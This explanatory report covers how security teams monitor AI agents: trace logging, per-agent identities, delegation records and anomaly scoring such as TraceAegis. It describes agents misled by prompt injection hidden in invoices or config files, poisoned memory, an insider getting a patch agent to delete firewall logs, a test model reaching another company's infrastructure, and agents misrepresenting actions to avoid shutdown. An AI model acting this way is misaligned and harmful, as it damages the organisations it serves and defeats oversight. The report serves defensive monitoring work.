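# How security operations change when they must detect anomalous AI behaviour

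## What security operations detect, and what AI agents change

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems, investigates alerts and responds to incidents. Its analysts have traditionally looked for known malicious objects, such as a virus file or a criminal's web domain, and for people or programs behaving oddly. AI agents complicate both jobs. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps, such as reading files, sending email, changing records and running commands. The organisation that deploys the agent gives it an account and permission to do these things. If someone hijacks the agent, or it makes a serious mistake, the logs may show only an approved program doing permitted things in an unusual order.

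### From log to response

In *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says a SOC's job is to limit the damage from attacks that get past an organisation's preventive controls. The SOC works from logs, which are records that firewalls, servers, laptops and applications keep of events such as logins, programs starting and connections to outside addresses. It collects these logs in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which the NCSC describes as correlating them, checking them against rules and producing alerts for triage. Triage is the initial decision to close, investigate or escalate an alert.

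The middle of that process is laborious. In *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), the Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that one device may label an internet address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and that clocks run in different time zones. Until someone reconciles these differences, the SIEM can't connect a string of failed logins on one machine with a successful login on the next. Coverage matters as much, because if an organisation has twelve servers managing its user accounts and only ten send logs, the SOC can't see what happens on the other two. Once the data is in order, the SIEM applies rules, compares activity with a baseline (a model of normal activity) and checks it against threat intelligence (current information about attackers and their methods).

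When an analyst judges an alert to be real, the security team may cut a machine off from the network, block some traffic or revoke a password. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software can take some of these steps automatically by following a prepared playbook. The Australian centre advises against SOAR for organisations that lack an established SIEM or an experienced team, since a badly tuned playbook will shut out ordinary users.

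Two other tools supply much of what analysts look at. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each laptop or server, records which programs start and what started them, and can stop a program or isolate the machine. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) builds a baseline for each person, account and machine and scores departures from it. Simon Hunt, chief product officer of Securonix, which sells behavioural analytics, says UEBA is needed because access controls determine whether an identity may perform an action, but not whether the action makes sense in context.

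### Signatures, behaviour rules and anomalies

A signature is a pattern that identifies something already known to be malicious. The simplest example is a file hash, a short string of characters computed from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so a SOC can compare every new file on its machines with a list of hashes from known malware. The comparison takes almost no computing power, a match is nearly always right, and the analyst doesn't need to know how the organisation normally works. But changing a single byte of the file changes the hash. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, write that methods of this kind work only if someone has observed the threat before and it takes a form that defenders can recognise. Malware that alters its own code with each infection has long failed to meet the second condition,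 and some recent malware uses a language model to rewrite its code.

A behaviour rule is a hand-written condition that flags a kind of action, whatever file or account is involved. A common one fires when an office program, such as a word processor, starts a command shell, the program that lets users and other programs give the operating system direct instructions. Writing a document doesn't require a shell, but malicious documents often start one, so the rule can catch a malicious document that is too new to be on any hash list. Behaviour rules miss techniques that nobody has written a rule for, and they also raise false alarms, for example when the finance department has built a spreadsheet that starts a shell for a legitimate reason. Rules also depend on assumptions about who is acting. A coding agent may start command shells all day as part of its work, so a rule that treats every shell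 as suspicious would be useless for monitoring it.

An anomaly is activity that departs from the baseline. If an account suddenly downloads ten times its usual volume, the SOC can notice without a list of bad files or a theory of the attack. Anomaly detection is therefore useful against a thief with a stolen password or an employee copying the customer list before resigning. But unusual activity may be harmless. Downloads also spike when someone moves to a new laptop or closes the year's accounts, and because real intrusions are rare, even a small error rate can overwhelm analysts with false alarms.

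Anomaly detection also misses patient intruders. Suppose an account normally downloads 200 megabytes a day and the alert threshold is ten times that, or 2 gigabytes. An intruder who takes an extra 300 megabytes a day stays well below the threshold and has 9 gigabytes after thirty days. A lower threshold would catch this but would also raise more alerts about innocent people. A rule about the particular files being copied might catch it with fewer false alerts, if someone had thought to write one. This is why a SOC normally runs all three methods together.

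Dorothy Denning gave anomaly detection its general form in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesised that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, so intrusions should be detectable in its audit records. Her model keeps a statistical profile of each user's past activity, compares new records with the profile, reports departures from it, and updates it. The model does not require information about which weakness the intruder exploited.

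Engineers at SRI, a research institute, built NIDES, a system that ran such profiles alongside hand-written rules for known types of intrusion. Programs can be profiled as well as people. Hofmeyr (1998) modelled running programs by their system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and reported that short sequences of these calls distinguished normal from abnormal operation in several common UNIX programs. The study collected normal behaviour from runs that exercised as many ordinary uses of a program as possible and from a live environment, and it also used the live traces to study false positives.

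### The patch agent and the firewall logs

A scenario in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* illustrates the difficulty with agents. The centre wrote this guidance with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) of the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026 as a set of recommendations, which are not binding, and the agencies disclaim liability for anyone's reliance on it. Its authority comes from the agencies that signed it. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell calls it the first cybersecurity guidance from the five allied countries specifically on agentic AI, and suggests that it may shape later American regulation and procurement.

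In the scenario, an organisation gives an agent broad write access across the file system so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch on all machines and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions cover deleting the logs and nothing checks whether the person asking has the authority to order that. Each step is ordinary, although the agencies invented the case to illustrate a risk and cite no real incident.

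Signature matching does not help the SOC here, because the patch is genuine, the agent is the approved program, the account is the right one, and there is no malicious file. In security, an artefact is something an analyst can inspect and label malicious, such as a file, a domain or an internet address. The closest thing to an artefact in this case is a polite sentence in a prompt, and the same sentence might be a legitimate request if it came from a network administrator.

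The other two methods could still catch the agent. A rule that raises an alert whenever anything deletes firewall logs would catch it, unless someone had exempted maintenance accounts to reduce unnecessary alerts. An anomaly detector might also catch it if the agent had never accessed those logs before. But if the agent deletes old logs every week, the deletion the insider requested could match its normal behaviour.

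Even if an alert fired, the analyst would have trouble identifying the insider, because the system records the deletion under the agent's account and the entry doesn't mention the insider. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors describe a similar problem in another hypothetical case, where an attacker takes over a procurement agent through a compromised tool. The actions run under a trusted identity, so the audit logs "appear legitimate" and detection comes late. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with many privileges that is made to act for someone with few.

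The agencies' most direct remedies for the patch agent are preventive. They advise holding any request to delete logs until a human approves it, and running agents without write access to logs. These measures look like better protection than any detector, since an alert about deleted logs arrives after the logs are gone. Central collection limits the loss. If the firewall had been sending its records to the SIEM as it wrote them, investigators would still have a copy after the agent deleted the local one.

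### Whose agent it is, and who can observe it

Discussions of "detecting rogue AI" tend to run together three situations in which different people hold the evidence.

The patch agent belongs to the organisation that it harms. Someone may misuse such an agent directly, as the insider did, or hijack it through prompt injection, which means placing text in the agent's input, perhaps in an email that it reads, so that it follows someone else's instructions. The agent may also simply make a mistake. In all these cases the organisation is as well placed as it will ever be to detect the harm, because it chose the agent's tools, issued its credentials and can keep a trace, the ordered record of a run with its instructions, model calls, tool calls and results. It may not have done so, however. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors warn that tools may act outside the agent's own monitoring,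 and that the logs of long runs are so bulky and repetitive that useful signals are hard to extract.

The SOC has much less evidence to work with when the agent inside its network belongs to an attacker. The model may be running on someone else's computers, and the SOC can't see the instructions it received. It can observe only the agent's effects, such as logins, programs starting and connections between machines. Mittelsteadt and colleagues regard network operators as best placed to detect threats at this point, but they put distinguishing agent activity from human activity near the top of their list of problems that current methods are poorly equipped to solve. An attacker's agent can use the same administrative tools and programming interfaces as the organisation's own agents. The distinction may matter little in the first hour of a response, because a stolen account has to be shut off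 whether a human or an agent is using it. It matters more when the SOC has to estimate how fast the intruder will move and how many other targets it is working on.

The company that supplies the model can see the requests that reach its service and the accounts that send them, but not the victim's logs. This was enough for Anthropic to detect the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in September 2025. It may not be enough in general, because an attacker can divide an operation among several providers so that each one receives a harmless-looking fragment. If an attacker runs an openly available model on private hardware, no provider sees any of the requests.

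One event can be all three at once. Hunt recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model under test exploited a chain of vulnerabilities while pursuing its assigned objective and eventually reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agent was an intruder at Hugging Face, but it was also OpenAI's own agent and ran on a model that OpenAI supplied.

### Older methods, a new subject

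Detection tools work on recorded events, from which an analyst or a model has to infer intent, and the inference can be wrong. In a popular account, security teams are giving up the search for known-bad objects and learning to recognise intent instead. Evan Powell, founder of the detection company DeepTempo, argues along these lines in SC Media's *AI is changing the game for cyber defenders*. He writes that attackers who use AI log in with real credentials and blend into everyday activity, so detection has to work from the sequence and context of actions. His point about attackers is fair, but the history is less accurate, since Powell himself includes anomaly detection among the things older tools were built for. He also presents his alternative, deep learning on operational data, as an addition to existing tools.

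Intrusions without malware are not new either. In *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024), the NSA described attackers who use tools already present on a system instead of introducing malicious code. The NSA was announcing joint guidance, CISA's *Identifying and Mitigating LOTL*, which attributes the success of such attacks partly to the lack of conventional indicators of compromise, such as known-bad hashes and addresses, and partly to the many organisations that have never established a baseline. The guidance was written in response to human attackers, but both problems would largely apply to AI agents too.

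Signatures are still useful because criminals keep reusing old malware, and analysts do not have to investigate the infections that a hash list stops. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect the signatures of attacking agents to be harder to establish and shorter-lived than those of conventional attacks. Replacing signatures with behavioural analytics may not help, because they expect agents to weaken that too. Human intruders develop habits that defenders learn to recognise, but an agent could vary its methods from one attempt to the next and keep each action below the alert threshold. Mittelsteadt and colleagues are mostly forecasting, and they concede that almost nothing is known about how offensive agents behave.

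The biggest change is in what the SOC has to model. The UNIX programs in Hofmeyr's work ran fixed code, and each had a small range of sensible behaviour. An employee is far less predictable, but has working hours, a job that changes slowly and a manager an analyst can call. An AI agent has some of the properties of each. It is software, and it can work at any hour and much faster than a person. Yet the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors note that an agent may act differently on two prompts that look identical, because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding context or changes in its environment. Its operator can also swap the underlying model or connect a new tool, which may make the baseline out of date the same day.

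The account name is also a poor guide to what is normal for an agent. Hunt observes that agents sometimes act with their own access rights and sometimes inherit those of the user they are working for, so one agent may serve a payroll clerk and then an engineer. A single profile covering both users' work would make almost anything look normal. To separate them, the SOC needs to know who gave the agent each task and what they asked for, and an ordinary system log usually records neither.

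## Recording what an agent did and on whose authority

To judge an agent's action, an analyst needs to know the agent's task, who set it, and what the agent had read before it acted. Much of this information exists only inside the program that runs the agent, and it disappears when the run ends unless the program logs it.

In this invented example, a company uses an agent to read suppliers' invoices, check them against purchase orders and enter them in the accounts. Maria Chen, an accounts clerk, starts the agent each morning, and it normally reads about 40 documents a day. One day it does the following.

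| Time (invented data) | Event | Usual pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Chen starts the agent and tells it to process the day's invoices | Every working day |
| 09:01 to 11:38 | The agent reads 63 invoices | About 40 documents a day |
| 11:42 | The agent opens a supplier's contract, its 64th document of the day | It seldom opens contracts |
| 11:44 | The agent emails an address at northfield.example, outside the company | It has never contacted this domain |

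The table doesn't show whether the agent's behaviour was innocent. Suppliers send more invoices at the end of a quarter, and the agent may have opened the contract to check a disputed price, then written to a billing firm that the supplier had just hired. Or one of the 63 invoices may have contained hidden instructions to send the contract to a stranger.

### What to record for each run

To tell the two apart, the SOC needs a trace that can answer more questions than the table does.

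| Part of the record | What an analyst can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Agent identity and run number | Which agent acted, and which actions belong to the same task? |
| Versions of the model, prompt and tools | Has anyone changed the agent since it last behaved normally? |
| Person or agent who delegated the task | Did this person have the authority to order it? |
| Instructions received | Did anyone ask for an email to an outside firm? |
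| Data retrieved | Did a document contain text that could have redirected the agent? |
| Tool calls with their arguments | Which file, recipient and attachment did the agent choose? |
| Tool results | Did the action succeed, and how much data came back? |
| Memory writes | Did the agent save anything that could affect later runs? |
| Hand-offs to sub-agents | Did another agent do part of the work, and with what permissions? |

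The arguments and result of a tool call matter as much as the tool's name. A log of tool names would show only that the invoice agent used its email tool. The arguments would show whether it attached the contract, and the result would show whether the mail server accepted the message. If the contract was attached and the server refused the message, the company had a near miss. If the server accepted it, the company may have lost a confidential document. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors recommend putting tool use and results in the system logs, in a form that people can read, and recording what information the agent retrieved.

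The SOC needs a copy of any data the agent retrieved, or a reference to a fixed version of it. A file name may not be enough, because someone could edit a web page or shared document after the agent reads it and before the analyst does.

Some agents save notes and read them in later runs, so a memory write can connect runs that look unrelated. Suppose the hidden text made the invoice agent save a note that all Northfield contracts go to a certain address. The next day, the agent would send the next contract there even if that day's run contained no suspicious invoice. With a record of the write, an analyst can trace the second email back to the first day's invoice, and find and delete the note.

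Knowing why a system allowed an action also helps investigators. Kube Agentic Networking is a project for running agents on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. Its proposal *0033 Observability* would record the rule that allowed or denied each tool call. In the earlier case of the patch agent that deleted firewall logs, this record would have led investigators directly to the overly broad permission.

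### An identity for each agent

If the invoice agent logs in with Chen's account, the company's file and mail systems might record the last two events like this:

```
11:42:07  account=m.chen  read   /contracts/northfield.pdf
11:44:31  account=m.chen  email  billing@northfield.example
```

Chen could have produced the same log lines by opening the file and writing the email herself. If she denies doing so, the analyst can't check her answer against this log. Any baseline for her account also mixes her habits with the agent's. If the SOC disables the account to stop the agent, Chen can't use it to work either.

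With an identity of its own, the agent leaves a different record:

```
11:42:07  actor=invoice-agent  for=m.chen  run=4471  read   /contracts/northfield.pdf
11:44:31  actor=invoice-agent  for=m.chen  run=4471  email  billing@northfield.example
```

The analyst can now see that the agent took both actions on Chen's behalf during run 4471. The SOC can also suspend the agent without suspending Chen.

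Official advice agrees that each agent should have its own identity. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors want developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal", with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that Britain's NCSC likewise wants each agent to have a unique identity that distinguishes it from human users and from individual systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC published this advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, and that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

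A separate identity reliably identifies an agent only if no one else can use its key. The Australian centre and its co-authors warn that attackers can steal an agent's keys, especially if the organisation shares them among several agents or never changes them. A thief with the invoice agent's key would appear in the log as the invoice agent. If five agents shared the key, the log would not show which of them had acted, even if no one had stolen it.

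### Recording a chain of delegation

The `for` field is enough when one person instructs one agent. But agents can pass work to other agents, and the Australian centre and its co-authors warn that operators can't always see these hand-offs. They advise against letting an agent delegate on its own initiative unless the delegation has an expiry time and the system records the chain of grants. Suppose the invoice agent had handed its email to a separate mail agent. A record of the grants might look like this:

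```
grant=1  from=m.chen         to=invoice-agent  may=read invoices, email listed suppliers  expires=18:00
grant=2  from=invoice-agent  to=mail-agent     may=email any address                      expires=12:00
```

An analyst can follow the grants back from the mail agent to Chen. The log also shows that the invoice agent granted a permission it never had. Chen allowed it to email only listed suppliers, but it allowed the mail agent to email anyone. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, proposes a general rule that the agent that delegates work must sign a record of the delegation, the agent that receives the work may not have a wider scope than the agent that delegates it, and the monitoring system must raise an alert if it does. A system could check this as soon as the invoice agent issued the second grant, before any email went out.

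A complete chain can still mislead an analyst, because it shows only whose authority the agent used. If hidden text in an invoice caused the email, both grants lead back to Chen, although she never asked for it. To find out what prompted the email, the analyst has to read the instructions and the retrieved documents. In the patch agent case, by contrast, the person at the top of the chain was the culprit, so a delegation record would have identified them at once.

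### Current formats

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the data that software emits about its own operation. It records each operation as a span, which includes timing, and spans that share an identifier make up a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines standard fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, the model the agent requested, the model that answered, the conversation and the data source. In the April 2026 version, only the type of operation and the model provider are always mandatory. The agent's identifier is mandatory only "if applicable", and its name and version only if available, so a record can follow the conventions without identifying the agent. Software records instructions and messages only if the operator turns this option on.

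The conventions also lack a field for the person who delegated the task. The newsletter TinyFish argues that the conventions suit a developer who wants to know which version of an agent failed, but not an auditor who wants to know who authorised the agent and under what constraints. In the invoice case, a full set of standard fields could describe the agent and its model without naming Chen. The company can add its own field, but another supplier's agent may use a different name for it. The SOC then has to reconcile the two, as it already does with differently labelled internet addresses.

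The standard names also keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model provider, for example, so a detection rule that searches for the old name will miss newer records. The SOC may receive records in both the old and new formats at once, because OpenTelemetry tells existing software on version 1.36 or earlier to keep its old format by default.

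In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI to a separate repository, leaving only a notice, *Moved*, on the old page. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the new repository had no official release by 21 August and still labels the conventions as in development. The conventions now also cover planning steps and memory operations, which helps with cases like the poisoned note. But Wang points out that these records exist only if the software that runs the agent produces them.

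It is harder to establish what the major agent platforms export. Wang lists conventions specific to OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure AI Inference and AWS Bedrock, but these define a record's format and do not guarantee that a company's agents emit it. TrueFoundry, which published Wang's article and sells a gateway between applications and models, exports traces that combine the standard fields with its own additions. Wang still recommends verifying their exact compatibility. A buyer can test any platform by giving an agent a known task that includes a hand-off and a memory write, then checking which fields arrive in the SIEM.

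Sharif's AEBA draft is closer to what a SOC needs, because it aims to do for agents what UEBA does for people. Each event identifies the agent and the system that runs it, and includes a time, a sequence number, a type and a set of details. Event categories include tool calls, delegation and payments. The draft also requires a signed event whenever someone changes the agent's code, dependencies or model, so that an analyst can tell an announced upgrade from an unexplained change in behaviour. However, the mandatory fields don't include the person who requested a task. The draft's sample event records the tool, recipient, amount and outcome of an agent's 2,500-dollar payment to a merchant, but not who ordered it.

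AEBA is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. The task force has not adopted it as a standard. The version of 15 April 2026 expires on 17 October and reports no trial of the format. A SOC can still use the draft's list of fields, and the draft explains how to translate them into log formats that existing SIEMs accept.

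### Where the record breaks

Even a platform that exports every field records only what it can observe. When the invoice agent calls a tool, the trace contains the request and the reply but may not show what the tool did in between. Suppose the agent uses an outside service to convert currencies, and the service keeps a copy of every invoice. The trace would show the exchange rate that came back but not the copying. Scripts cause a similar problem inside the company. If an agent writes and runs a program that opens thousands of files, the trace records a single tool call.

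Connecting the records on both sides of the call is part of the remedy. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of linking models to other software. OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP send the trace's identifier with each request, so the tool's own records can join the same trace. This works only if the operators of both systems support it. For everything else, the SOC needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's software. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to collect access, proxy and network logs from the agent's sandbox, the restricted environment in which it runs, alongside transcripts and traces. Network logs could show the thousands of files leaving, but not what the currency service did with an invoice after receiving it.

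Some agents go unrecorded because the SOC doesn't know they exist. An employee might, for example, connect an agent to a work mailbox with their own password. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors recommend keeping a registry of authorised agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it. This should expose a forgotten agent that has its own identity, but not the one in the mailbox, which logs in as an employee with legitimate access. A laptop that contacts a model provider every few seconds throughout the night might reveal it. The centre and its co-authors don't estimate how many agents run unregistered, so a SOC shouldn't assume that its registry is nearly complete.

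Log volume becomes a problem even when coverage is good. Each time an agent calls its model, it usually sends the earlier conversation again. Suppose each of 40 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The first call then contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 80,000. If the SOC logs every call in full, it stores 1.64 million tokens, about twenty times the 80,000 tokens of distinct text. OpenTelemetry tried recording each message as a separate event instead, but Greptime says that long conversations then produced so many small events that they were painful to query and correlate.

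The Australian centre and its co-authors recommend "storage-efficient" logging without specifying a method. A SOC could store each message once and have every call refer to it. Developers often keep only a random sample of runs to monitor performance, but that is a poor substitute. If the company keeps one run in ten, it has a 90 per cent chance of losing the only run in which someone hijacked the invoice agent. Few measurements are available to help a SOC plan. Sharif states that agents generate events at ten to a thousand times the human rate, but gives no source. The official guidance contains no figures, so an organisation has to measure its own agents in a pilot.

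Full logging also creates a privacy problem. The invoices may contain names, home addresses and bank details, and Chen may mention a colleague's illness in an instruction. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, which helps explain why it makes recording them optional. But those messages are the best evidence of prompt injection. A company that keeps the default of not recording them will know that the invoice agent sent an email but may never learn which invoice prompted it. Shortening the messages is risky because the hidden text may be in the part the software cuts.

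A reasonable compromise is to keep the list of actions in the SIEM and the full text in a separate store that few people can open and that deletes old entries sooner. Wang advises deciding, before any recording starts, where to capture content, what to filter out, how long to keep it and who may retrieve it. Passwords and access keys are easier to keep out of the logs. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests having a proxy add them to requests without showing them to the agent, which keeps them out of the transcript.

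Investigators also need to trust the record, which they can't do if the agent could edit it. Under Sharif's draft, each event contains a hash of the previous one. If someone changes the email address in event 102, its hash no longer matches the one stored in event 103. Deleting event 102 leaves a gap in the sequence numbers. A digital signature on every event prevents an outsider from recalculating the hashes to hide a change.

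These measures protect events only after the software has recorded them. They don't help if the software never records an event or if it signs a false one. The draft allows either the agent or the system that runs it to sign events. Signing by the system is safer, because a hijacked agent that can use its own key could sign a false account of its actions. The signing system should also send each event promptly to storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. The NCSC recommends making logs immutable where possible.

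Many agents write a plan before acting and a summary afterwards. These can help an analyst follow a long trace, for example by naming the invoice that led the agent to open the contract. But the analyst should not rely on them alone, because the model generates them in the same way as any other output and they may not match what the agent did. The Australian centre and its co-authors note that an agent can misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, and that language models also invent plausible statements without any such aim. They recommend flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its observed behaviour, and checking its reports against system logs. If the invoice agent's summary for the day mentions 63 invoices and no email, but the mail server's log shows that it sent one, the analyst should trust the log.

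## Modelling normal agent behaviour and scoring deviations

A good trace shows that the invoice agent read 64 documents, opened a contract and emailed an unfamiliar domain, but the SOC still has to work out how unusual that was. The simplest methods count events. More complex ones examine the order of the agent's steps, the data passed between them, or whether the steps suit the task.

### Counting events

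A statistical baseline starts from a number that the SOC can record for every run or every day, such as the documents an agent reads. The SOC calculates the mean of the past values and their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from the mean. It then gives each new value a z-score, the number of standard deviations between that value and the mean:

z = (observed value − mean) ÷ standard deviation

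Suppose the invoice agent reads an average of 40 documents a day, with a standard deviation of 8. On the day it emailed Northfield, it read 64, so z = (64 − 40) ÷ 8 = 3. If the daily totals followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), a score of 3 or more would occur by chance on about one day in 740.

Document totals are unlikely to be so regular, because the agent's busiest days fall at the end of each quarter. If it averages 60 documents on those days, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 64 documents score only 0.4. The SOC could keep a separate baseline for quarter-ends, but would need years of records to make that baseline reliable.

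A document count also can't reveal that morning's more worrying events, the contract and the email. The SOC could count emails to northfield.example, but the agent has never sent one before, so the mean and standard deviation are both zero and the formula divides by zero. For events like this, a SOC can use rarity instead, by checking whether the agent, or anyone else in the company, has ever contacted the domain.

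### Comparing an agent with its peers

A peer group is a set of similar agents or users whose activity serves as a baseline for each member. Suppose the company runs twenty invoice agents for twenty subsidiaries. If all of them read far more than usual on 30 September, the end of the quarter probably explains it. If only Chen's agent did, an analyst has more reason to investigate.

Similar agents are harder to identify when each does a different job. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026), by a data scientist at the business software company Salesforce, proposes letting an algorithm form the groups. Huang computes more than 30 features for each agent from sources such as system logs, including the data it accesses, the wording of its database queries and the internet addresses it uses. The k-means algorithm treats each agent as a point with one coordinate per feature. It starts with a chosen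 number of centres, assigns each agent to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its agents, and repeats until the groups stop changing. An agent that remains far from its centre is a candidate for investigation.

The result depends on how many groups the analyst chooses and how much weight each feature gets. If an administrator has given every agent in a group the same excessive permissions, an agent that misuses them in the same way as the others will lie close to the group's centre. Huang describes a proof of concept and gives no detection rate.

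A related proposal is to measure how far each session departs from three baselines, the histories of the user, the agent and the customer organisation, and combine the results. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a page on a wiki about AI security, traces it to *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a talk that Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang gave at a security conference in March 2026. Handelman (2026), in *[un]prompted 2026* lists both as security data scientists at Salesforce. They work on Agentforce, a platform on which the company's customers build their own agents. In the invoice case, the email to Northfield might be new for both Chen and the agent. But if the purchasing department writes to Northfield every week, the organisation's baseline would make the email look less suspicious.

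Salesforce can't inspect its customers' prompts, so the speakers worked from records of what agents did. According to notes on the talk's transcript, they measured how many database calls an agent made in a session, what share of the available data it retrieved, and whether it touched sensitive or rarely used fields. They also tried scoring the complexity of database queries, expecting a thief to write elaborate ones. This failed because agents write the queries themselves, so the score mostly reflected the agent's design. Simple counts of calls and of access to sensitive data worked better.

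The system produced fewer than 30 alerts from about 1.8 million prompts a day, across more than 12,000 active agents. That is a manageable workload, but any detector will produce few alerts if its operators set the threshold high enough. The notes don't include how many alerts were real or how many attacks the system missed. The system scored sessions in batches, with a delay of 12 to 24 hours, so it might not have reported the Northfield email until the next day.

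A deviation on all three levels may be little more evidence than a deviation on one, because the levels can rise together. At the end of a quarter, for example, Chen's work, the agent's work and the company's total all increase. The wiki page calls a deviation on all three levels "statistically near-impossible by chance". This would be true if the levels varied independently, since the chance of a z-score of 3 or more on each would then be about one in 400 million.

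### Scoring the order of steps

A sequence model takes an agent's tool calls in order and estimates how likely each one was, given what came before. In the simplest version only the previous call matters. The surprise of a step, in bits, is

surprise = −log2 P(next tool | previous tool)

where P is the share of past occasions on which the agent followed the previous tool with this one. A step with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit.

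| Step (invented data) | How often the agent has taken it | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| After reading an invoice, look up its purchase order | 970 times in 1,000 | 0.04 bits |
| After reading an invoice, open a contract | 2 times in 1,000 | 9.0 bits |
| After opening a contract, send an email | 5 times in 20 | 2.0 bits |

Opening the contract scores about 9 bits, roughly as surprising as flipping nine heads in a row. The email scores only 2 bits because the agent often writes to a supplier after opening its contract. The calculation uses only the tools' names, not their arguments, so an email to a stranger scores the same as one to a regular supplier.

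Sequences matter most when an agent does the usual things in the wrong order. The invoice agent should read an invoice, look up the purchase order and then enter the invoice in the accounts. If it enters every invoice before looking up the order, the number of calls to each tool stays the same, but the step from reading to entering would have a high surprise. *TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case from a security exercise at a technology company. An agent that looked for software vulnerabilities normally verified its findings and then wrote a report. The testers hid instructions in a configuration file that made it write the report first, which left the report incomplete or corrupted.

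A step that the agent has never taken has an estimated probability of zero, which makes its surprise score infinite. A common remedy is to add one to every count. If the agent has ten tools and the SOC has recorded its next step after each of 1,000 invoices, a new step scores about 10 bits. With records of only 20 invoices, it scores about 5 bits, because a short history is weak evidence that a step is abnormal.

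The SOC must also combine the scores for single steps into one score for the run. An average works badly for long runs, because one 9-bit step among 190 raises it by less than 0.05 bits. The highest single-step score, or the highest total over a few consecutive steps, would keep such a step visible.

A model that looks only one step back also misses connections between distant steps, such as opening a contract in the morning and emailing someone in the afternoon. Hofmeyr's work on UNIX programs used short sequences of system calls. Longer sequences need far more history, because ten tools allow 100 different pairs but 10,000 sequences of four.

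### Learning the structure of a task

Agents often vary the order of steps that don't depend on each other, and a sequence model will flag harmless variations that are missing from its history. Liu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and Ant Group built TraceAegis to learn which orders matter. Its input is a log of tool calls with their arguments and results, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record without access to the agent's prompts.

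One example in TraceAegis is a simulated agent at a clinic. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, queries a triage tool for recommended departments, and then collects a checklist from each department. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, it may call orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. TraceAegis builds its model from past runs in four steps.

1. It gives each tool a level, starting from the earliest position at which the tool appears in any run. It then lowers levels where necessary until they are consistent across all the runs. The keyword tool ends up on level 1, the triage tool on level 2 and the departments together on level 3, because the agent calls them in any order.
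2. It splits each run into short units that follow the levels. The run above becomes "keywords, triage, orthopaedics" and "keywords, triage, psychiatry".
3. A language model writes a rule for each unit from the data in the calls, for instance that knee pain led to orthopaedics.
4. The language model merges the rules for identical units. If a patient with arm pain also went to orthopaedics, the merged rule accepts either complaint.

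To test a new run, TraceAegis splits it the same way and checks whether each unit has occurred before. A run fails this check if it calls orthopaedics before the keyword tool. If every unit is familiar, a language model compares the data with the merged rules. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department follows a familiar route but fails this comparison. TraceAegis labels each run normal or abnormal.

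Liu and colleagues tested the system on the clinic agent and on an agent that files procurement requests. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs contained unfamiliar sequences, which they provoked with improper requests or malicious tool results. The other half followed familiar sequences but had the wrong content. In one of these runs, the agent sent a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, to the equipment division.

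For comparison, the researchers had five language models judge the runs on their own, then used each model inside TraceAegis. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are high only if a detector catches most anomalies and most of its alerts are correct.

| Language model | Clinic, alone | Clinic, with TraceAegis | Procurement, alone | Procurement, with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
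| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |

The largest gain was on misdirected procurement requests, where GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of 150 alone and 130 with TraceAegis. The levels contribute more to the results than the rules about content. DeepSeek-V3's score for the clinic fell from 0.965 to 0.756 when Liu and colleagues removed the levels, but only to 0.908 when they removed the rules. Without levels, the language model mixed visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single muddled rule.

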